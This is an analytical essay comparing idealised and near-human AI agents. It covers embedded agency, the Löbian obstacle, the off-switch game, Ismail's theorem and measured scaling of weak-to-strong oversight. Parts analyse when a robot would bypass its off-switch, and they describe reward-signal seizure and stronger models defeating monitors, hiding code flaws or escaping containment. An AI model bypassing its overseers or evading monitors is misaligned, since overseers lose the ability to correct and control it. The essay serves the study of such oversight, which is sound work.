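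No real computer could finish this search. It took another 47 years, and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning (skipping branches that can't affect the result), before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Even so, Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what a chess program had to do.

Any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an infinitely powerful one. So if nobody can write a program that would solve the problem with infinite computing power, nobody can write one that solves it with finite power. According to *unbounded analysis*, AI alignment is still at this stage, since nobody can write a program that would be a nice AI even on an impossibly large computer.

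This argument is valid, but it doesn't mean theorists must find the unlimited solution first. Engineers now train networks to do things they couldn't have programmed by hand, with no equivalent of Shannon's tree to guide them. This is only partly reassuring for alignment, because people who can't say what a nice AI would do, even in principle, will have trouble checking whether training has produced one.

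Exact definitions also make criticism harder to evade. When someone pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had meant a different machine. Someone who assumes a "human-level machine" can nearly always make that reply.

### The agent outside the world

Unlimited computing power is one false assumption, and models of perfect reasoners often come with others. *unbounded analysis* lists four:

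- The agent knows its environment perfectly.
- It can simulate the whole environment, so it must be larger than the environment, or the environment must be very simple.
- The environment waits while the agent works out its next move.
- Nothing passes between the agent and the environment except the agent's sensory inputs and its actions.

AIXI has all of these except perfect knowledge. Limiting its computing power wouldn't be enough to put it inside the world. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) observe that earlier theories kept the agent's computation outside the environment even when they accounted for computing limits. One such theory was the computer scientist Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which builds in the constraints of real computers.

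*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the resulting problems, contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees through a screen, affects only through a controller, and can hold entirely in his head. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than the world she acts in, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it, and the true world isn't among her hypotheses. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and can damage or improve those parts. There might also be copies of her elsewhere.

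AIXI is in Alexei's position. It considers only computable environments, and it is incomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains it. If it were somehow running a robot, it couldn't represent the fact that an anvil dropped on the robot's computer would end its thinking.

For an agent in Emmy's position, even choosing is difficult. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, wants as much money as possible, and knows its own program. The program searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, the agent takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Such a proof seems impossible, but let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

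1. Suppose that S has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and the agent will take the $5.
2. S is then true. The agent does get $5, and it doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S counts as true in elementary logic because its "if" part is false.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning too. It can therefore prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, whoever can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. So S has a proof after all, and the agent takes the $5.

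AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its action as a free input to the environment, not as a fact about the environment that it might prove.

Theorists have started to fill these gaps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to an embedded agent whose possible environments can include other universal agents. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped develop for learners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment.

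### What the near-human assumption keeps

A near-human machine has Emmy's limits from the start. Suppose two companies each give such a machine an afternoon to negotiate a supply contract. Neither machine can work out every consequence of every clause or simulate the other completely, and each may misjudge how urgently the other side needs a deal. Plain AIXI can't consider a rival like itself, so a theorist who wanted to model this negotiation between two perfect reasoners would need an extension like the one Meulemans and colleagues propose.

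Near-human machines also have to reason, which takes time and can go wrong. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz remarks that an ideally rational agent does not need to reason to extend its knowledge, because it already knows whatever follows from what it knows. This makes ideal agents a poor model for some practical questions about supervision, such as whether an extra hour of thought would help or whether a second machine would catch the first one's mistakes.

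We also have billions of examples of human-level agents. People are smaller than the world and can injure their own brains, yet they still take the $10. A theorist can suppose that the machine handles these problems about as well as people do and move on to the question about contracts or jobs. There are now also machines worth examining. *unbounded analysis* argues that the AI programs of its day were often poor guides to how advanced agents would behave, but a reader notes on the page that this described programs from a decade ago and that nobody can claim it confidently any more.

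But saying that a machine "copes as well as people do" doesn't explain how it copes. *unbounded analysis* warns against adding a "residual term". For example, someone who notices that AIXI ignores its own hardware might add a term for "all effects on the agent's own hardware" to its calculation without saying how to compute it. This gives the confusing part of the problem a symbol but doesn't resolve it. The near-human assumption can hide a problem in the same way. This is harmless if the question is who will lose their job, but an engineer who wants to know how a machine could safely rewrite its own program needs the missing explanation.

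The assumption also tends to bring in human traits unrelated to intelligence. A human negotiator gets tired, can be in only one meeting at a time, and worries about being fired. Genewein and colleagues note that, by contrast, a machine's owners can copy it together with its memories, pause it, move it to another computer and restore it from a backup. Today's language models can also take in several books in seconds. A machine that drafts a contract no better than a person may still be available in ten thousand copies, so a theorist should say whether "human-level" describes one copy or all of them.

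Even a single copy may think very differently from a person with the same score. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that people need deep, coarse concepts because they communicate slowly relative to how much they think. Machines with faster inputs and outputs might form different concepts, or shallower ones. Training on human data seems to give machines human concepts to some degree, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough. If a lawyer and a machine each get 5% of contracts wrong, they may get different ones wrong, so a supervisor who looks for typical human mistakes may miss the machine's.

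### Which arguments need human level at all?

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* sorts the abilities that make a machine worth worrying about by whether they depend on a comparison with people. Its example of an absolute threshold, which doesn't depend on how clever people are, is a machine that resists being switched off. The machine would have to know that it is a computer with an off-switch and that it is less likely to reach its goals if someone uses the switch. It would also have to plan backwards from goals to actions across many subjects.

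A relative threshold depends on people. One example is cognitive uncontainability, Arbital's term for a machine's ability to find options that we didn't think of and can't effectively search for.

Let M and H be the machine's and people's scores for the relevant ability. An absolute threshold has the form M ≥ c and a relative one has the form M − H ≥ d, where c and d are fixed numbers. Changing the people while keeping the machine the same can affect only whether the relative threshold is met. For example, a chess program can castle against any opponent, but many of the moves that surprise a novice would not surprise a grandmaster. Similarly, better forecasting tools might help people foresee more of a machine's plans, but they wouldn't affect the machine's knowledge that it has an off-switch.

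So only arguments about relative thresholds need an assumption about human level. A theorist who wants to discuss shutdown can assume a machine with the two abilities that Arbital names. A human-level machine would also work, since people have both abilities, but that assumption is stronger than the argument requires. It could also mislead readers into thinking that a machine below human level is safe to switch off, when such a machine might have both abilities and still be very bad at most jobs.

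A near-human machine can reach some relative thresholds, but others are far above it. Equally good chess players often surprise each other, so a machine can come up with things we didn't think of even when Δ is zero. Arbital reserves "strong" uncontainability for cases where we don't know all the rules and might not recognise a solution even if we saw it, like an 11th-century person looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. Assuming a small Δ in the relevant subject largely excludes such cases. A machine of any intelligence would find nothing new in the game of noughts and crosses, although it might still distract or bribe a human opponent.

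A reader who assumes that Yudkowsky wrote the entry accuses him, in a comment under it, of equivocating about which machines matter. To the reader, Yudkowsky sometimes seems to hold that researchers should focus on extremely powerful agents, and at other times that most of the key difficulties arise at intermediate levels, where machines are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The reader would prefer control systems that work across a wide range of abilities.

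The complaint seems fair, because some arguments concern an "efficient" agent, which never makes a mistake that people could predict, while others concern a machine that badly misjudges how people will react. A result about the first needn't hold for the second. Naming the capability threshold for each problem helps readers see which machine an author means, but it doesn't settle which machines researchers should study.

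### When a false assumption does no harm

Both idealisations are inaccurate, so both need to be checked against Laymon's test, which says that a system closer to the ideal should behave more like it. AIXI's unlimited computing power does fairly well, at least in theory, because some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power. Some results about AIXI are informative even about machines that are not close to it. For example, no possible agent can have a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI.

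AIXI's separation from the world is a poor assumption for real machines, even powerful ones. A machine with more computing power is still part of the world, and a huge data centre has more parts that can break than a laptop does. Results that depend on the separation therefore don't become more reliable as machines improve.

How much harm a false assumption does also depends on the question. *unbounded analysis* compares some alignment research to working out how a cannonball could circle a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. That is a sensible way to learn how anything can stay in orbit, but it leaves out air drag, which may entirely determine when a particular satellite will fall.

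The essay gives an example of the same error in AI theory. Suppose a theorist asks how a machine could trust a successor it has designed, and assumes that the machine can simulate the successor exactly. This makes the problem trivial. But a machine that can do this must be larger than its successor, so the theorist has excluded the case of interest, in which the successor is at least as capable. One warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. Fixing Δ is the same error if the question is whether machines will pull ahead of people, because the answer is then built into the assumption.

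| Idealisation | Allows | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner (AIXI) | exact definitions and proofs; ceilings that apply to every machine; a test of whether anyone understands a problem in principle | running out of time to think; damage to its own hardware; rivals like itself, unless the theorist extends the model |
| Near-human machine (Δ zero or small) | mistakes, ignorance and limited time; rivals of similar strength; evidence from people and existing systems | solutions that people couldn't recognise; very large gaps; a gap that grows during the argument |

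## What can agent theory prove about a machine as capable as its overseers, or slightly more so?

Theorists have proved several results that compare one reasoner with another, such as a chess player with an opponent or a machine with the person who holds its off-switch. Few of these results mention human-level intelligence. To apply one to a near-human machine, we have to identify the ability being compared, which differs from result to result, and work out what follows when the capability gap, Δ, is zero or small.

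### Predicting a better player

According to the Arbital article *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in subjects too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a greater-than-human intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it because, he said, neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

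The argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose someone who plays worse chess than Deep Blue could predict its move in every position. They could then play those moves in their own games and be as good as Deep Blue, which contradicts the assumption that they are worse. So there must be moves that they can't predict.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) extends this to everything a superintelligence decides. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which is impossible because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. This argument holds only if the person must predict all of its decisions, since someone could predict that it will take the centre square in noughts and crosses without being as smart. The paper also accepts that people may predict such a system better than chance.

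Arbital's entry claims only that people can't predict Deep Blue's moves without machine aid. A reader objects that a person could predict them exactly by doing all of the program's calculations on paper, which is true but would take far too long. Anyone with a computer and a copy of the program can predict the moves by running the copy. A supervisor could do this too, but its usefulness depends on giving the copy the same information that the original will have.

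At Δ = 0 the argument no longer works. Predicting an equally good opponent would only let you play as well as you already do, so there is no contradiction. (You may still fail to predict them for other reasons.) When Δ is slightly above zero, the argument applies but proves very little. With a gap of 100 Elo points, the weaker player's expected score is 36% instead of 50%. Suppose the weaker player copies the stronger one's moves whenever they can predict them, and each failed prediction turns a draw into a loss and so loses half a point. One failure every three or four games would then account for the whole gap. A supervisor could foresee almost everything a slightly better machine does, which is reassuring unless a single surprise can do great harm.

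### Predicting the result but not the moves

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a program gets better, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

If you are playing chess against Deep Blue and have no idea which of its 20 legal moves it will choose, you can give each a probability of 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, could pick its moves at random using your probabilities. You would assign the same probabilities to either program's next move, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

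If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something good that you missed, so you should expect to do worse. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably just drawn a bad one, so you should expect to win sooner. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could calculate the result of the game from its beliefs about each move in each position. People can't, so they can learn something from knowing Deep Blue's aim that they can't work out from their probabilities for its moves.

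This confidence about results depends on the gap in ability. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent will usually win, but either of two equal players may win. An overseer in conflict with a machine of equal ability may therefore be unable to predict either its moves or who will win. Equal ability is less of a problem when there is no conflict. If an engineer asks a human-level machine to design a footbridge, and the machine is really trying to do so, it will probably succeed about as often as a human engineer would.

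The prediction also requires some idea of what the machine is trying to do, though Arbital points out that we can sometimes manage with less. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that they were there to carry power efficiently, even if we didn't know what the power was for.

### Approving a successor

The overseer can also be a machine. If an AI system designs a replacement better than itself, Vinge's Principle implies that the system must approve the design without knowing exactly what the replacement will do.

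Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), models this situation with agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, with similar goals, which then do the same. It calls such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats. The difficulty is how the first agent could know that its successors will behave. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a purely logical system where all the agents share the same axioms, trusting a successor means being able to prove that its conclusions will be true.

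Suppose that the old program and the new one follow the same strict rule: take an action only after finding a proof that it is safe. Both look for proofs in the same formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The old program needs an argument like this:

1. The new program will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action that the new program takes will be safe.

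The problem is the second step. The old program also reasons in T, so it would have to use T to prove that T is reliable. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove.

Let S be "opening valve 7 is safe". To trust the new program with the valve, the old program has to prove that if T proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if T already proves S. The same holds for every other action the new program might take, so the old program can't approve them all with one general argument. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, means that the old program would have to settle each case in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a better successor. If T did prove that everything it proves is true, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the ones that cause explosions, and its proofs would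 be worthless.

A program can trust a logically weaker successor. Let T₁ be the theory T with added axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. An old program that reasons in T₁ can use these axioms to trust a new one that reasons in T. But the new program lacks these axioms, so its own successor must be weaker still. A program that starts with 100 layers of such axioms can approve 100 generations, each with one layer fewer than its parent. A successor of equal strength is therefore already a hard case, and a stronger one is no easier, because a theory that can't prove itself sound can't prove a theory that contains it sound either.

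"Strength" here means which statements a theory can prove, and it has little to do with intelligence. If the old program reasons in T₁ and the new one reasons in T, the old program can trust the new one even if the new one thinks a million times faster and is far better at finding proofs. Two programs that share a theory run into the obstacle whether they are dim or brilliant. So the result doesn't show that people can't trust a machine of their own intelligence. A mathematician who accepts the axioms of set theory also accepts that the usual axioms of arithmetic are true, and can rely on a machine that proves theorems from the arithmetic axioms, however clever it is.

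### Does the Löbian obstacle matter for real machines?

The problem raised by Löb's theorem still applies to a near-human machine with limited time and memory. The original theorem concerns reasoners that can search for proofs of any length, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources.

Löb's theorem can also help two equals cooperate. Suppose two programs play a game once, in which each can cooperate or cheat, and each can read the other's code. Both follow the rule "cooperate if you find a proof that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise cheat". Both will cooperate if they can search for long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". If S has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate,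 so S will be true. Anyone who reads the code can prove this conditional, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of S, which both programs find.

The obstacle applies to agents that insist on proof, which is a more serious reason to doubt that it matters. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents who reason with probabilities don't face it. Armstrong didn't show that such agents can trust their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including several that follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent sticks to the policy that looked best before it made its observations. People and current AI systems rarely prove that an action is safe before taking it, so agents that reason with probabilities seem the more relevant case for a near-human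 machine.

Critics of the MIRI research add that engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method works for all programs. The same point limits what follows from *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), which proves that no program for checking the safety of a highly expressive AGI can be free of errors, cover every case and finish in a practical amount of time all at once. Part of the proof uses Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues applied to intelligence. Another part uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which is about finite structures, so replying that real computers are finite isn't enough.

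However, the result rules out only the combination of all three properties. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" doesn't cover every case, but it could still be very useful. The result also doesn't depend on the capability gap, because the proof doesn't compare the machine with its overseers.

### When would a machine let people switch it off?

People who can't prove that a machine is safe might still be willing to run it if they can switch it off, as Turing suggested in 1951. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine has an incentive to let them. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The robot's goal is to get as much value for that person as possible, but it isn't sure what U is. It can do one of three things:

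- **Act** without asking, which yields U.
- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.
- **Defer**, by announcing the action and waiting. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Write q(U) for the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and E for the robot's expectation. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

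E[q(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

If the person never makes mistakes, they allow every good action and stop every harmful one, so deferring to them can't be worse than acting or switching off. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful, even if it is 99.9% sure that the action is good. The robot learns from the person's decision without giving anything up, and such information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

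If the switch-off is unrelated to U, as when lightning strikes the switch, the robot never does better by deferring. Human decisions to switch the robot off fall somewhere between this case and the decisions of an infallible judge.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. The person misjudges it with probability e, whether it is good or bad. The values are then:

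- **acting:** 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10;
- **deferring:** 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

For p = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should defer if e is below 0.4. It should accept correction even from someone who is wrong a third of the time. For p = 0.95, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so e must be below 0.05 for deferring to be better. The better-informed robot gains less from deferring and should not defer to a person who is wrong 10% of the time.

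As long as p is at least 0.5, deferring is better exactly when e is less than 1 − p, the probability that the robot is wrong if it acts. The robot should therefore defer when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. On this one judgement, the robot's accuracy is M = p and the person's is H = 1 − e, so the capability gap is Δ = M − H = p + e − 1. Deferring gains the robot 10(1 − p − e) points, or −10Δ. The gain is positive when the person is the better judge, zero when the two are equally good, and negative as soon as the robot is better.

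Near parity, the robot has little to gain by refusing to defer. If it is right 95% of the time and the person 94%, deferring is worth 8.9 and acting is worth 9. The robot will act, but a penalty of slightly more than 0.1 for bypassing the person would change its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention such a penalty as a possible extension of their model. If the robot is still right 95% of the time (p = 0.95) but the person is wrong 35% of the time (e = 0.35), Δ is 0.3, and the penalty would have to exceed 3.

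When p = 0.95 and e = 0.1, the robot gains nothing by asking for the person's opinion and then deciding for itself. If the person says no, the probability that the action is good falls from 95% to only about 68%, because a mistaken veto of a good action is still more likely than a correct veto of a bad one. The expected value of the action is still positive, so the robot would go ahead anyway. Letting the person make the final decision would lower the robot's score by 0.5 points on average.

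### Toddlers, designers and other complications

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off-switch, because it has good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

They also analyse people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is more realistic than a fixed e. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

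σ² × E[q′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here q′(U) is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person responds to the action's real value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the particular model of human error, which it calls typically unrealistic. It shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, the robot's choice depends only on five statistics.

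Overconfident robots are hard to correct, so a designer could try to make robots defer by making them less sure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too little confidence isn't very useful, because it no longer knows which actions are worth proposing. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so it could be large for a general machine.

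The model also leaves out some things that matter for a machine slightly above human level. It covers a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself whether to act. The model also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the person, so the results don't apply to a machine with other goals. In the worked example p and e are independent, but in practice a more capable machine may propose actions that are harder to judge. Greater capability would then raise both p and e, and the machine would stop deferring sooner than we would expect from the rise in p alone.

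### Ismail's impossibility theorem

In the off-switch game, the person sees a proposed action. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, considers a person who can read the machine's entire strategy, and proves that under certain assumptions no superhuman AGI can exist. The theorem concerns games in which two players take turns and see every move. The players' interests may partly coincide, unlike in chess. The person and the machine play each game repeatedly, swapping roles, and one outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher however often they play. By Ismail's definition, a general machine is superhuman if

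- it outperforms the person in at least one game,
- the person doesn't outperform it in any game, and
- experts wouldn't judge its strategy to be below the human average in any game.

The definition sets no minimum margin, so a machine can qualify if it ties with the person in every game but one and is slightly ahead in that one. The machine in the earlier three-task example leads by 50 points in proving theorems, but it wouldn't qualify if the tasks were games, because it is behind in running projects.

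Ismail makes three assumptions about the person. "Access" means the person can read and copy the machine's source code at any point in the game, and so knows its strategy. "Rationality" means the person chooses the best response to that strategy. "Freedom of the Mind" means the machine can't always predict what the person will do, whether by cloning the person's brain or in some other way.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which players take turns to stop or continue. Suppose there are ten moves, and whoever stops at move k gets k + 1 points while the other player gets k − 1. If nobody stops, the first player gets 12 and the second gets 10. At move 10, the second player gets 11 points by stopping and 10 by continuing, so should stop. The first player can foresee this, and should stop at move 9 to get 10 points instead of 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so the first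 player should stop immediately and take 2 points, leaving the second with none.

In experiments, people overwhelmingly don't stop at the first opportunity in long games of this kind, and they earn much more as a result. The machine therefore has two kinds of strategy, and each disqualifies it:

- If it stops at once, it earns much less than ordinary people do, so experts would call its strategy below average.
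- If it continues for a while, the person can exploit its plan. Say it intends to stop at move 7. The person stops at move 6 and gets 7 points to the machine's 5. When they swap roles, the person can again stop one move before the machine would. The person outperforms it.

Ismail extends the argument to machines that sometimes choose at random. The theorem rules out superhuman AGI only if Access, Rationality and Freedom of the Mind all hold. The journal version, *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (Ismail, 2024), renames some of the assumptions and states that relaxing any one of the four makes the other three consistent. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) explains that a superhuman machine remains possible if the person can't work out the best response, can't obtain or understand the machine's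 strategy, or is predictable.

Real people would probably fail the first two conditions. Ismail assumes a machine with finite computing power but a person who finds the best response in every game. In chess, that would take the impossible search that Shannon described. Reading the code is also not enough for an unaided person to know the strategy because, by Vinge's Principle, they can't work out every move of a better player. The person could run a copy of the machine, as Ismail allows, but that would compare the machine with a person who has the same machine.

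In the centipede game, information seems to matter more than intelligence. A fairly dull player who knows the opponent will stop at move 7 can work out that they should stop at move 6. If the machine could read the person's plans instead, it would win by the same margin. Ismail recommends strict regulation of digital brain cloning and wide access to AI research. These measures affect who can read whose plans, so they make sense as ways to keep people from being outplayed. But publishing source code would help only people who can tell from it what the machine will do.

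Ismail also says that the theorem does not predict when such a machine will be built, or whether anyone could build one in practice.

### Measuring oversight across a gap

The results so far concern idealised players. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones. In each of four games, one model plays the overseer, called the Guard, and another plays the Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Depending on the game, the Guard judges a debate, looks for the hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, checks a program for a hidden flaw, or tries to keep an AI system contained in a simulated scenario.

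Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play each other and used the results to give every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. They measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected skill at any one game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't play at all. Above that minimum, its skill rises linearly with general ability until it reaches a point where more ability no longer helps.

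The first test was a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can bring the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always force a win, so nobody can improve a program that uses this rule. The language models' programs roughly followed the expected pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

In the oversight games, what matters most is how much each side's performance improves with general ability. In Debate, more capable judges did better on three of the four question sets, but more capable debaters did not. On the fourth set, neither role improved much. In the code-checking game, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. The same 100-point gap in general ability can therefore produce a large gap in one kind of oversight and a small one in another.

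For the same reason, equal general ability doesn't imply an even contest. In the code-checking game, even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. The Guard's chance of success also changes smoothly around parity. If a game is even at Δ = 0 and general ability helps both sides equally, that chance falls only from 50% to about 49% at a gap of 10 points, and it keeps falling as the gap widens.

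### Oversight in several steps

If a machine is too capable for people to oversee directly, they could divide the gap into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It aims to keep each overseer nearly as capable as the model it oversees, but every step has to succeed, so the probability of overall success is the product of the steps' probabilities.

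Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Guard has a 300-point advantage when both sides are equally capable, that general ability helps both sides equally, and that the final system is 400 points above the first overseer. If the first overseer oversees the final system directly, in a single step, the Houdini is ahead by 100 points and oversight succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard is ahead by 100 points in each and wins each 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. With three equal steps, the Guard wins each 72% of the time, but all three succeed only 38% of the time, so two steps are best. If the Guard had no advantage when both sides were equally capable, one step would be best, with a success rate of 9%.

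Engels and colleagues made the same calculation with the lines they had fitted to the four games. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | detect a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
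| Wargames | keep a simulated AI system contained | 9.4% |

Debate's rate of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. The other three games have much lower rates, but a random player almost never wins them. The estimated rates fall further as the gap grows, with Debate levelling off near 50%.

These figures are estimated success rates for whole chains of oversight, and they assume that the straight lines continue and that the steps are independent. The models played assigned roles in fairly simple games, and Chatbot Arena measures what people like as well as what models can do. The overseers were also language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about human supervisors.

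A success rate that sounds high can be too low if overseers have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues consider the case where a single failure means losing control permanently. If each round of oversight has a 10% chance of failing (an invented figure), the chance of still being in control drops below half after seven rounds.

### Which results depend on parity?

The off-switch result changes at parity, if parity means that the robot and the person are equally good at judging the proposed action. In the two-outcome example, the robot defers when the person is the better judge and acts when the robot is. Vinge's Principle also applies only once the machine is the better player. The Löbian obstacle appears when the successor's theory is as strong as its parent's, regardless of which agent is more intelligent.

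Oversight success, confidence about who will win a contest, and the minimum number of moves the weaker player must fail to predict all change gradually with the capability gap Δ. A theorist can therefore assume Δ = 0 when calculating them and expect the answers to be nearly right for a machine slightly above human level.

Gumbau Mezquita's limit on certification doesn't depend on the gap between machine and overseer. Neither do the absolute thresholds that Arbital lists, such as a machine's ability to recognise that its programmers may get in the way of its goals. Ismail's theorem reaches the same contradiction whether the machine's lead is narrow or enormous. But whether a machine would gain by bypassing its overseers can depend on how their judgement compares with its own. In the off-switch example, Δ = 0 is the only value at which bypassing them makes no difference, so a theorist who sets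 the gap to zero for simplicity should also work out what the machine would do just below and just above zero.

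## Which arguments about society and safety rest on human-level machines, and do they hold for stronger ones?

Some conclusions about human-level machines also hold for stronger ones, just as a stronger person can break down any door that a person of average strength can. Other conclusions are less secure, just as a guard who can restrain a person of average strength may not be able to restrain a stronger one.

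A conclusion carries upward if its truth for one machine implies its truth for every more capable machine. Conclusions such as "even a human-level machine could do this" tend to carry upward, as long as the stronger machine is at least as good at every task involved and costs no more to run. A higher average score isn't enough, because it can hide a lower score on one of the tasks. Conclusions about what people could do, such as check the machine's work or strike a bargain with it, are less likely to carry upward.

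### Several hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky argues that machines with merely human abilities could soon rival the human workforce in number. He assumes a machine that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it, the one-off process that creates it, costs far more than running a copy afterwards. He measures both costs in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication:

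1. Training the first such machine takes 10^30 FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of running time, or 300 million copies for a year each.

The 300 million copies would equal about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so if the copies worked at human speed without sleeping, they could put in the hours of about 1.3 billion employees. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how quickly the developer trained the machine. Hardware that finished the training in 100 days could run over a billion.

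Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power a human-level machine would need, partly by comparison with biological brains. He chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. He assumes that running the machine takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes ten times the report's central estimate of what would be available that year. He says that the central estimates would give even more copies, at a later date.

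Only the ratio of the two costs matters to the result, and evidence since 2022 points in both directions. Growth in training runs and falling running costs both help Karnofsky's argument. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. They estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four a year, so a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Prices for a fixed benchmark score have fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, though competition between suppliers accounts for some of that.

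On the other hand, current models often reason at length before they answer, so each answer takes more computing power. Genewein and colleagues also allow that more advanced systems might need much more computing power, and that developers might use a large part of their supply for research instead of running copies. If a human-level machine needed 10^17 FLOP per second to work at human speed, a thousand times Karnofsky's figure, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies, which is comparable to the staff of a large company and far smaller than the human workforce.

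### Is there work for them to do?

An economy could have the computing power for 300 million workers without having work for them. If a trading firm suddenly gained a million employees, its managers couldn't write the job descriptions, let alone coordinate them all. Many results also depend on steps in the physical world. A new drug needs clinical trials, a factory and a regulator's approval, which take time however many chemists worked on the molecule. But software and some kinds of research are easier to divide among many workers, and companies that had already automated much of their work would have some practice in using machine workers.

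Cost limits who could do this. At the 2021 price of about a dollar per 10^17 FLOP, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of that year's world output. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, the same run would cost about $23 billion in 2036. A few companies and governments could pay that, and a government in an arms race might use its hardware to fly drones or watch its borders rather than to design products. Rivals might also have their own machines within a year or two.

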